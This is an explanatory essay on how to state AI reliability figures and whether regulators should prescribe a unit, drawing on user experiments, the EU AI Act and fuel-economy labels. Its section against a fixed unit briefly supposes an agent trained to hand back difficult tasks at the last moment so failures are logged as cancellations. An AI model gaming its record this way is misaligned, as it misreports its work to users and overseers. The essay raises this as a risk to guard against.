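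The formula is least reliable for the rare failures that good AI systems have. It treats the office agent's failure rate of 1 in 500 tasks as if it were about 1 in 46, eleven times the actual rate. But in the farm insurance game, only a third of players insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing a fortune, so people sometimes treat such a chance as if it were zero. Developers therefore can't reliably predict whether "99.8% correct" or "0.2% wrong" will make users more careful.

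### Which cases the rate covers

A detector can be 95% accurate even though most of its alarms are false. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport scanner that sounds an alarm for 95% of bags containing a threat and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. One bag in 100 contains a threat. Out of 10,000 bags:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bags with a threat | 95 | 5 |
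| 9,900 harmless bags | 495 | 9,405 |

The scanner's hit rate, the share of threats that set off the alarm, is 95%. But only 95 of the 590 alarms are for actual threats, so its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is 16%. Its negative predictive value, the share of bags with no alarm that contain no threat, is 99.95%. An officer deciding whether to search a bag needs one of the predictive values, because the officer knows whether the alarm has sounded but not whether the bag contains a threat.

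Many AI products are alarms of this sort, including fraud detectors and systems that check other systems' work. Suppose a second AI reviews the office agent's tasks and flags 90% of the failures and 5% of the successful tasks. Over a year of 1,250 tasks, it would flag about 2 failures and 62 successful tasks, so only about 1 flag in 29 would be real. A user who expected 90% of the flags to be real would soon feel misled and might stop looking at them. Ignoring the flags would be a mistake, because checking all the flagged tasks would take about 2 hours a year and save about 4 hours.

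Du and colleagues tested whether it matters which of these rates people see. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones on course while looking for people in the drones' photographs, but they could see only one of the two displays at a time. A detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a person and otherwise stayed silent. Each student did 50 ten-second trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one. One group saw each detector's overall success rate, another saw its two predictive values, and the third saw its hit rate and its correct rejection rate, which is the share of empty scenes for which it stayed silent. Before starting, the students had to calculate their group's rate or rates from an example until they got it right.

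The groups differed most clearly when the detector gave no alert. The table shows the most relevant figure each group saw and how often the group left the photographs unchecked.

| Group saw | Weaker detector: figure | Left unchecked | Stronger detector: figure | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 92% | 84% | 97% | 91% |
| Overall success rate | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 69% | 38% | 89% | 60% |

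Every group used the same detectors, but the share of the weaker detector's silences that students left unchecked ranged from 38% to 84% across groups. Students who saw predictive values checked the photographs least often, so they had more time for steering. Those who saw hit rates had the lowest combined scores for the two tasks, 9.9 and 11.4 points out of 15, compared with 11.0 and 12.2 for those who saw predictive values. The three groups' ratings of trust didn't clearly differ, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect.

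Du and colleagues conclude that predictive values led to more appropriate reliance because people could use them directly. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that people relied on the detector more when they saw a larger number. Across the six figures in the table, from 69% to 97%, the share left unchecked rose with each increase in the figure. The largest numbers here were also the most relevant, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people understood the numbers or reacted to their size.

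The alarms offer a partial test because the predictive value for an alarm, meaning the share of alarms that were right, was the smallest of the figures. For the weaker detector it was only 54%, while the hit rate was 87%. Students who saw the hit rate reported a threat without checking after 33% of alarms, and those who saw the predictive values did so after 18%. With about 20 students in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if people mistook the hit rate for the share of alarms that were right.

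If nothing distinguishes one silence from another, the best policy is to check after every silence or after none. Du and colleagues instead treat leaving 92% of silences unchecked as ideal when 92% of silences are right, which isn't quite the right standard. Checking after a silence from the weaker detector could gain at most 5 points in 8% of cases, or about 0.4 points on average. If students lost more than that in steering each time they checked, they should never have checked. All three groups probably checked too often, and several students said they found steering boring and preferred looking at the photographs.

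A serious drawback of publishing predictive values is that they depend on how common the problem is. If one bag in ten contained a threat, 68% of the same scanner's alarms would be real instead of 16%. A developer can measure a hit rate once and publish it for all customers, but a predictive value measured at one company may be badly wrong for another. The developer could instead publish the hit and false-alarm rates with a small calculator that lets each customer enter how common the problem is.

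People may still prefer the less useful figure. Yin and colleagues describe a survey by Kay and colleagues in which people judged whether imaginary AI products performed acceptably. Respondents tended to give more weight to the hit rate than to the share of alarms that were right, though the balance varied between products.

Even researchers can confuse these denominators. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people look for naval mines in sonar images with help from an automated aid. Half of the images contained a mine. The aid was right 83% of the time in both blocks of images, but in one block it gave twice as many false alarms and missed fewer mines. The researchers told half of the people in advance that false alarms occurred in 24% "of the trials" in that block and 12% in the other. Those were the rates for images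 without a mine, but the rates for all images were 12% and 6%.

People who heard the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more than people who didn't, and their own tendency to report mines changed less when the aid's setting changed. But they trusted it about equally at both rates, so they seem to have responded to hearing about the aid's errors rather than to the specific rate. Du and colleagues describe an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which people also rated a target-spotting aid more favourably after learning how many mistakes it had made.

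Greater trust in the aid didn't clearly help people. After some practice, they found mines correctly 84% of the time without the aid and 81% or 82% of the time with it. If disclosing any failure rate makes a system seem more honest, companies have a commercial reason to publish one in whatever unit they like, and users may trust the company more without using the number.

### An experiment that would vary only the unit

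None of these experiments changed only the unit of a failure rate. Yin and colleagues changed the rate itself. Du and colleagues kept each detector the same but showed the groups rates for different sets of cases, and those rates contain different information. To find out whether the unit matters, researchers would have to describe one agent's failures per decision, per task, per hour and per year, and make sure every user could convert between them.

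One way to do this would be a two-week trial of two simulated office agents, one that fails 1 task in 50 and one that fails 1 in 10. Both fail more often than the office agent in the earlier examples because, at that agent's rate of 1 in 500, 82% of people would see no failures in 100 tasks. All participants would read that a task takes 6 minutes and involves 20 decisions, and that a typical user hands over 5,000 tasks a year. Each group would then see the failure rates in a different form.

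| Form of the failure rate | Better agent | Worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | no figure | no figure |
| Failures per 1,000 decisions | 1 | 5 |
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 20 | 100 |
| Failures per 100 tasks | 2 | 10 |
| Failures per 1,000 hours | 200 | 1,000 |
| Failures per year of use | 100 | 500 |

Comparing people who see "2 in 100" with people who see "20 in 1,000" would show how much of any difference in behavior comes from the size of the numbers, since both versions give the same failure rate per task. If those two groups behave alike but the group with hourly figures behaves differently, the unit matters.

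The researchers should record what people do rather than how they feel about the agents. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425). For the office agents, the main measure would be whether people checked each task before accepting it. Researchers could also ask people to bid for each agent's help, as Anthis and colleagues did for the diagram tool, to see whether they would rather do the work themselves.

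Payment should penalize both too much checking and too little. Suppose that a check costs the user 5 cents and always finds a failure, and that each missed failure costs $1. An unchecked task loses 2 cents on average with the better agent, so users should accept all of its work. It loses 10 cents with the worse agent, so they should check every task. Over 100 tasks with each agent, a user who did this would lose $7 on average, compared with $10 for checking every task and $12 for checking none. The best unit would be the one whose users lost the least money, which need not be the one that made them most cautious or most trusting.

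If nothing on the screen distinguishes a failed task from a successful one, users can do no better than accept everything from the better agent, even though Raees and Papangelis argue that people who accept everything from an accurate system are merely complying with it.

The experiment could still test whether people check at the right moments. For example, one task in ten could involve deleting files, with a loss of $4 for each missed failure. Checking those tasks would be worthwhile even with the better agent, since each check would cost 5 cents and save 8 cents on average. Researchers could also score correct and failed tasks separately, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does for AI advice. They would count the correct tasks that people accepted without checking and the failures that people caught.

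Two weeks would be long enough to see whether the unit still has an effect once people have experience with the agents. Each person would give each agent ten tasks a day for ten working days, or 100 tasks per agent. They would learn about the failures they had missed at the end of each day, when the losses came out of their pay. With about 400 people in each group, or 2,400 in all, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups as small as a fifth of the typical spread between individuals.

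If the groups checked differently on the first day but not on the last, the unit would matter mainly to new users and to people whose systems fail too rarely for them to learn the rate from experience. If the differences lasted, a poorly chosen unit could cost users money for as long as they used the agent.

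## Should regulators prescribe the unit?

Nobody has yet run an experiment to find out which unit for reporting AI reliability helps users most, so regulators who wanted to prescribe one would have no direct evidence to guide them. So far they have mostly left the choice to companies.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most direct duty to state how accurate an AI system is. The duty covers high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, exams and policing, and many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the accuracy that buyers can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Neither article prescribes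 a unit. A metric can be any relevant measure of performance, so choosing the metric lets a provider decide what to count failures against.

The instructions are for the organisation that deploys the system, so the recruiter or nurse who relies on its output may never see the figure. The office agent probably wouldn't be covered, because filing expenses and booking rooms are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

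These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

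Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard that requires providers to select, declare and validate accuracy metrics. The request defines accuracy broadly, as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for. The Commission also asked for metrics specific to certain systems "where justified", so a standard could prescribe a unit for some uses without a new law.

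The request set a deadline of August 2025. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In February 2026, one draft still covered both accuracy and robustness, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By July, the list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) included no general accuracy standard. A German project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August as the start date for a separate part on accuracy. The drafters may be reusing the earlier text, but they are very unlikely to finish this year.

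The finished standard will probably not fix a unit either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the new part as not specific to any sector. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the standards to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to providers, because those choices involve value judgments that standards bodies usually avoid.

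A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), shows how much freedom this leaves. In its example, the provider of a system that sorts false complaints from genuine ones chooses a metric called the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. A score of 0.9 would mean that, given a random false complaint and a random genuine one, the system rates the false one as more suspicious nine times in ten. An official couldn't work out from this score how many genuine complaints the system would wrongly flag, although the guide names that as the risk to avoid.

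US rules don't fix a unit for AI accuracy either. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued non-binding draft guidance for medical devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the guidance recommends formats for labelling and for model cards, which are short summaries of what a model does and how well. Manufacturers choose the performance measures that suit their device.

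Crash reporting for automated vehicles has the opposite gap, because the regulator has defined the failure but not the exposure. Under an order first issued in 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order doesn't require them to report miles driven, so readers can calculate a rate only for companies that publish their mileage, as Waymo does.

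### Miles per gallon

The best-known evidence on prescribed units comes from US fuel-economy labels, which gave efficiency in miles per gallon for decades. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed in *The MPG Illusion* (2008) that this unit leads people to misjudge how much fuel a more efficient car saves.

A car that does m miles per gallon burns d/m gallons over d miles. Raising m by one saves d/m − d/(m + 1) gallons, which equals d/(m(m + 1)). Over 10,000 miles, that is 42 gallons for a car that does 15 miles per gallon, but 11 gallons for one that does 30. Most people assume that each extra mile per gallon saves the same amount. When Larrick and Soll asked 77 students to rank five pairs of old and new cars by the fuel saved, 60% ranked them by the difference in miles per gallon, and 1% got the order right.

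In another of their experiments, 171 people advised a town that could replace one of two groups of 100 cars.

| Replacement | Gain in miles per gallon | Gallons per 100 miles | Fuel saved per car over 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mpg cars with 19 mpg cars | 4 | 6.67 to 5.26 | about 140 gallons |
| 34 mpg cars with 44 mpg cars | 10 | 2.94 to 2.27 | about 67 gallons |

Replacing the less efficient cars saves twice as much fuel as replacing the more efficient ones. Only 25% of people chose that option when they saw miles per gallon, compared with 64% when they saw gallons per 100 miles.

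Developers would create the same illusion by advertising the number of tasks between failures. Suppose one agent improves from 50 tasks between failures to 100, and another from 500 to 1,000. For someone who hands over 1,250 tasks a year, the first improvement cuts failures from 25 to 12.5 and the second from 2.5 to 1.25, even though the second looks ten times as large. "1 in 500" has the same problem, because the number that changes is in the denominator.

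The better unit for fuel economy depends on the purpose. Gallons per 100 miles suits a buyer who drives roughly the same distance whatever the car, but a driver with two gallons left who wants to know whether they will reach the next filling station needs miles per gallon.

In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation redesigned the US fuel economy label, starting with model year 2013 cars. They added gallons per 100 miles and how much more or less a buyer would spend on fuel over five years than with an average new car, but kept miles per gallon as the largest figure.

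The extra figure's effect on sales is hard to determine because the new label reached all new cars at about the same time and changed several things at once, leaving no group of buyers to compare. The closest evidence comes from experiments. In *Metric and Scale Design as Choice Architecture Tools* (2014), Adrian Camilleri and Larrick varied how they described fuel use to people choosing between cars in online surveys. People were most likely to prefer the efficient car when they saw fuel costs over 100,000 miles, whether or not the fuel savings covered the car's higher price. The format therefore made people favour efficiency without making them better at judging when it was worth paying for.

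In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (2019), Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel gave new-car shoppers information about fuel costs and found no detectable effect on the average efficiency of the cars they actually bought. Their experiments tested extra information, not a change of unit. Still, the contrast with the town experiment is a warning for AI regulators that a better unit can fix a mistake in arithmetic without changing many purchases, because buyers also weigh other things, as car shoppers do with size, price and looks.

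### Servings and side effects

Food regulators have chosen different units for nutrition labels. EU rules require figures per 100 grams or 100 millilitres and let manufacturers add figures per portion. US labels give figures per serving. A fixed weight makes it easier to compare two cereals, while a serving is closer to what people eat.

Like an AI task, a serving varies in size and someone has to define it. The FDA bases serving sizes on how much people usually eat, and in 2016 it raised the serving for ice cream from half a cup to two-thirds of a cup because people were eating more. A small enough serving can also let a label list zero grams of a main ingredient. A Tic Tac weighs about half a gram and is mostly sugar, but its US label has listed 0 grams of sugar because one mint counted as a serving and makers may round amounts below half a gram down to zero. A label per 100 grams would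 list more than 90 grams.

European medicine regulators prescribed a set of words as well as a unit. A side effect is "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the people who take the medicine, and "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. But patients don't know these definitions. Peter Knapp and colleagues told some patients that constipation was a common side effect of a drug and gave others the percentage (*Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, 2004). On average, patients who saw the word estimated the risk at 34%, and those who saw the number estimated it at 8%. For a rare side effect, the estimates were 18% and 2%. EU leaflets now put numbers beside the words.

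Bands like these would be even more confusing for AI unless regulators also prescribed the unit. The office agent's failures would be "rare" per decision, "uncommon" per task and "very common" per year of one person's use. The bands are also wide, so agents that failed 1 task in 110 and 1 in 990 would both be "uncommon".

### The case for a mandate

Without a rule, companies can quote whichever unit makes their product look best. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer app with a claimed "99.8% accuracy". If 2 people in 1,000 had melanoma, an app that told everyone they were healthy would also be 99.8% accurate, while missing every case. If a rule required companies to report the share of melanomas found, the maker of that second app would have to report 0%.

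Buyers also need a shared unit to compare products. Suppose a rival does the office agent's jobs in 5 decisions instead of 20 and gets 1 decision in 5,000 wrong. If any wrong decision ruins a task, the rival fails about 1 task in 1,000, half as often as the office agent. But a buyer who compared the two on failures per decision would think the rival was twice as bad. The buyer also couldn't compare them if one company published failures per decision and the other published failures per hour, unless both also said how many decisions a task takes and how long it lasts.

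Market pressure may not be enough to make companies publish comparable figures. Some economists would expect it to be, because if buyers assume the worst about any company that withholds a figure, every company except the worst has a reason to publish one. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this reasoning in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or hide a number from another. Players revealed favourable numbers and hid less favourable ones, and many of their counterparts were not suspicious enough when a number was hidden. A flattering unit is probably even harder for buyers to detect, because the company has published a true figure and doesn't appear to be hiding anything.

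### The case against

Opponents of a prescribed unit think AI products differ too much for a regulator to choose well. Choosing a metric means deciding which errors matter most. For a melanoma detector, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider multiplying one kind of error by a factor that reflects its importance, but point out that this means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. A unit fixed in law would impose one answer on every hospital, including those with good reasons to choose another. But companies that choose their own metric make the same judgment, usually with less public scrutiny than a regulator.

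Companies can also improve their reported figures under a fixed unit by redefining what it counts. Suppose the law required them to report failures per task. The office agent's maker could split each task into four smaller ones, so that a mistake would usually spoil only one of them. The published rate would fall from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 2,000, but the user would still have the same number of mistakes to fix. The maker could also train the agent to hand difficult jobs back at the last moment and record them as cancelled.

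A figure can become less accurate even when its unit stays the same, as happened with fuel consumption figures for cars. European rules have long required official figures, but the International Council on Clean Transportation found in *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) that cars burned about 9% more fuel on the road than in official tests in 2001, and 42% more by 2015. Manufacturers had learned to prepare cars for the test. The regulators' mistake was in the test conditions, since litres per 100 kilometres was a good unit.

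California had similar trouble with driverless cars. For years it required companies testing them to report their miles and how often a human driver had to take over. Companies had to judge for themselves which takeovers safety had required, and they could improve their rate by testing on easier roads. The federal crash order is harder to evade in one respect, because it applies if the software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore can't avoid a report by having the software switch itself off just before a collision. An equivalent rule for agents would count a failure even if the agent had handed the task back shortly before.

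A fixed unit may also outlast the technology it suits. Electric cars burn no petrol, but American buyers were used to miles per gallon, so the Environmental Protection Agency created a "miles per gallon equivalent" that treats 33.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity as a gallon. AI is changing much faster than cars. In March 2025, when the best agents had a time horizon of about an hour, a regulator might reasonably have defined a standard task as an hour of skilled work. Less than two years later, the best public models can complete much longer tasks, and a rate for one-hour tasks would no longer describe the work that people most need to check.

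### Four options

Regulators could choose one unit for every AI product or a different unit for each kind of use. They could also let companies choose the unit and require them either to publish the underlying counts or to prove that users understand the figure.

| Option | Can companies still choose a flattering unit? | Does it suit different uses? | Main opening for gaming | How well would it age? |
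|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for all | No | Poorly | Redefining the unit | Badly |
| One unit per kind of use | Only by choosing the category | Fairly well | Picking the category and the size of a task | It would need regular updates |
| Raw counts | Yes, but anyone can convert it | Well | Overlooking failures | Well |
| Test of understanding | Yes, unless the test exposes it | Well | Easy questions and repeated attempts | Well |

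**One unit for all** AI systems would be the simplest rule to enforce. Failures per task would match how people hand over work, but a chatbot's answer and a week of programming would each count as one task, so the rates wouldn't be comparable. Counting failures per hour of skilled human work would correct for task size, and the office agent would still fail once in 125 clerk-hours however its maker divided the work. But that unit makes little sense for a medical scanner, whose users need to know how many tumours it misses.

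Prescribing one unit for each kind of use would solve most of that problem. Developers could report the share of answers with a serious error for assistants, failures per 1,000 tasks of a stated size for agents, and both the share of faults missed and the share of alarms that are false for systems that watch for faults. Safety engineers already use different units for equipment that operates only when needed and equipment that runs continuously.

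Standards bodies are dividing up AI too, but by technique. CEN's *prEN 18281* (2026) is a draft on evaluating computer vision, and the international standards body ISO has a draft on classification, regression, clustering and recommendation. These categories help engineers more than users. A camera that checks biscuits for cracks and a scanner that checks lungs for cancer both use computer vision, but a missed crack matters far less than a missed tumour. Grouping products by the decision the user has to make would be better for a label.

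Some products would fall into two groups. An office agent might answer questions in the morning and watch a server overnight, and its maker would prefer to report a figure only for the use that went better. The regulator could require a figure for each use that makes up more than, say, a tenth of the product's work.

**Publishing raw counts** would let buyers, journalists and insurers calculate any rate they wanted. The maker of the office agent might publish these for one quarter:

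| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Users | 640 |
| Tasks | 200,000 |
| Decisions | 4 million |
| Hours of running | 20,000 |
| Failures | 400 |
| Users with at least one failure | about 300 |

Anyone could then work out that the agent fails 1 task in 500, or once in 50 hours. The last row also shows how failures are spread across users, which no single rate does. If all users face the same risk, about 300 of the 640 should see a failure in a quarter. If the failures came only from an unusual accounting system that a tenth of users have, the row would show about 64, and buyers would know to ask what those users had in common. Counts would be more useful if companies split them by severity, kind of task and model version.

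Companies, however, don't know about every failure. The office agent's maker may never hear about a misfiled receipt, and a company that looked less carefully would publish better numbers. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of tasks. But in 2,000 tasks they would expect to find only about 4 failures, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,800. They would need to check around 50,000 tasks to get within about 20% of the true rate. Companies may also object that the counts reveal how much business they do, though a regulator could let them scale every count down by the same factor.

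Most users would never read such a table, and those who did would have to calculate the rates themselves. Raw counts therefore do more to keep companies honest than to inform someone about to hand over a task.

**Testing whether users understand the figure** deals with that problem directly. EU law already requires makers of medicines to consult patients about their leaflets. Under the European Commission's readability guideline, at least 16 of 20 people should be able to find and understand the answer to each test question. Regulators have taken smaller steps toward this for AI. A recital to the AI Act, which AESIA quotes, urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements, and the FDA draft has an appendix on usability evaluation.

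A test with 20 people is easy to pass by luck. If only 70% of users understood a figure, at least 16 out of 20 would still get it right about 24% of the time. A company that could try five times with new participants would have a 74% chance of passing at least once. With 100 people and a pass mark of 80, the chance of passing a single test falls below 2%. The regulator should therefore require a larger test and make companies report every attempt.

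The choice of questions matters more than the number of people tested. If the test only asked users to repeat the figure, a company could keep its most flattering unit. Nearly everyone can repeat "1 mistake in 10,000 decisions", and most people who heard the seat-belt announcement remembered its figure a month later but did not clearly change their behavior. A better question would be "If you give this agent 100 tasks, how many will probably go wrong?" or "Which of these ten tasks would you check?" Companies would then have an incentive to find the unit that helped users answer correctly. This option would also remain useful as the tasks changed, because the regulator could keep asking about the next 100.

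However, a figure can pass such a test and still be wrong. Users might correctly read a label as meaning 2 failures in 1,000 tasks when the agent actually fails 20 times. The figure therefore also needs to be based on reliable failure counts.

Prescribing one unit for all uses is the weakest of the four options, because it sacrifices too much relevance for comparisons that would often be misleading. The other three could be combined. Companies could publish audited counts, use them to calculate a headline figure in the unit for the product's kind of use, and test the wording on users. This would be expensive for a small developer, so it makes most sense for products that can do serious harm or have very many users.

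The counts should come first, because they are useful whichever unit turns out to be best. If a regulator fixed failures per task today and later research supported another unit, the old figures might be impossible to convert, but old counts would still be usable. In Europe, the new accuracy standard could call for counts and suggest a unit for each kind of use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that such standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to have complied. The suggested unit would then be a strong default, though a company with an unusual product could use another if it justified the choice. The Act's first accuracy duties start in December 2027, so there is still time to run a two-week trial of different units before regulators choose any.
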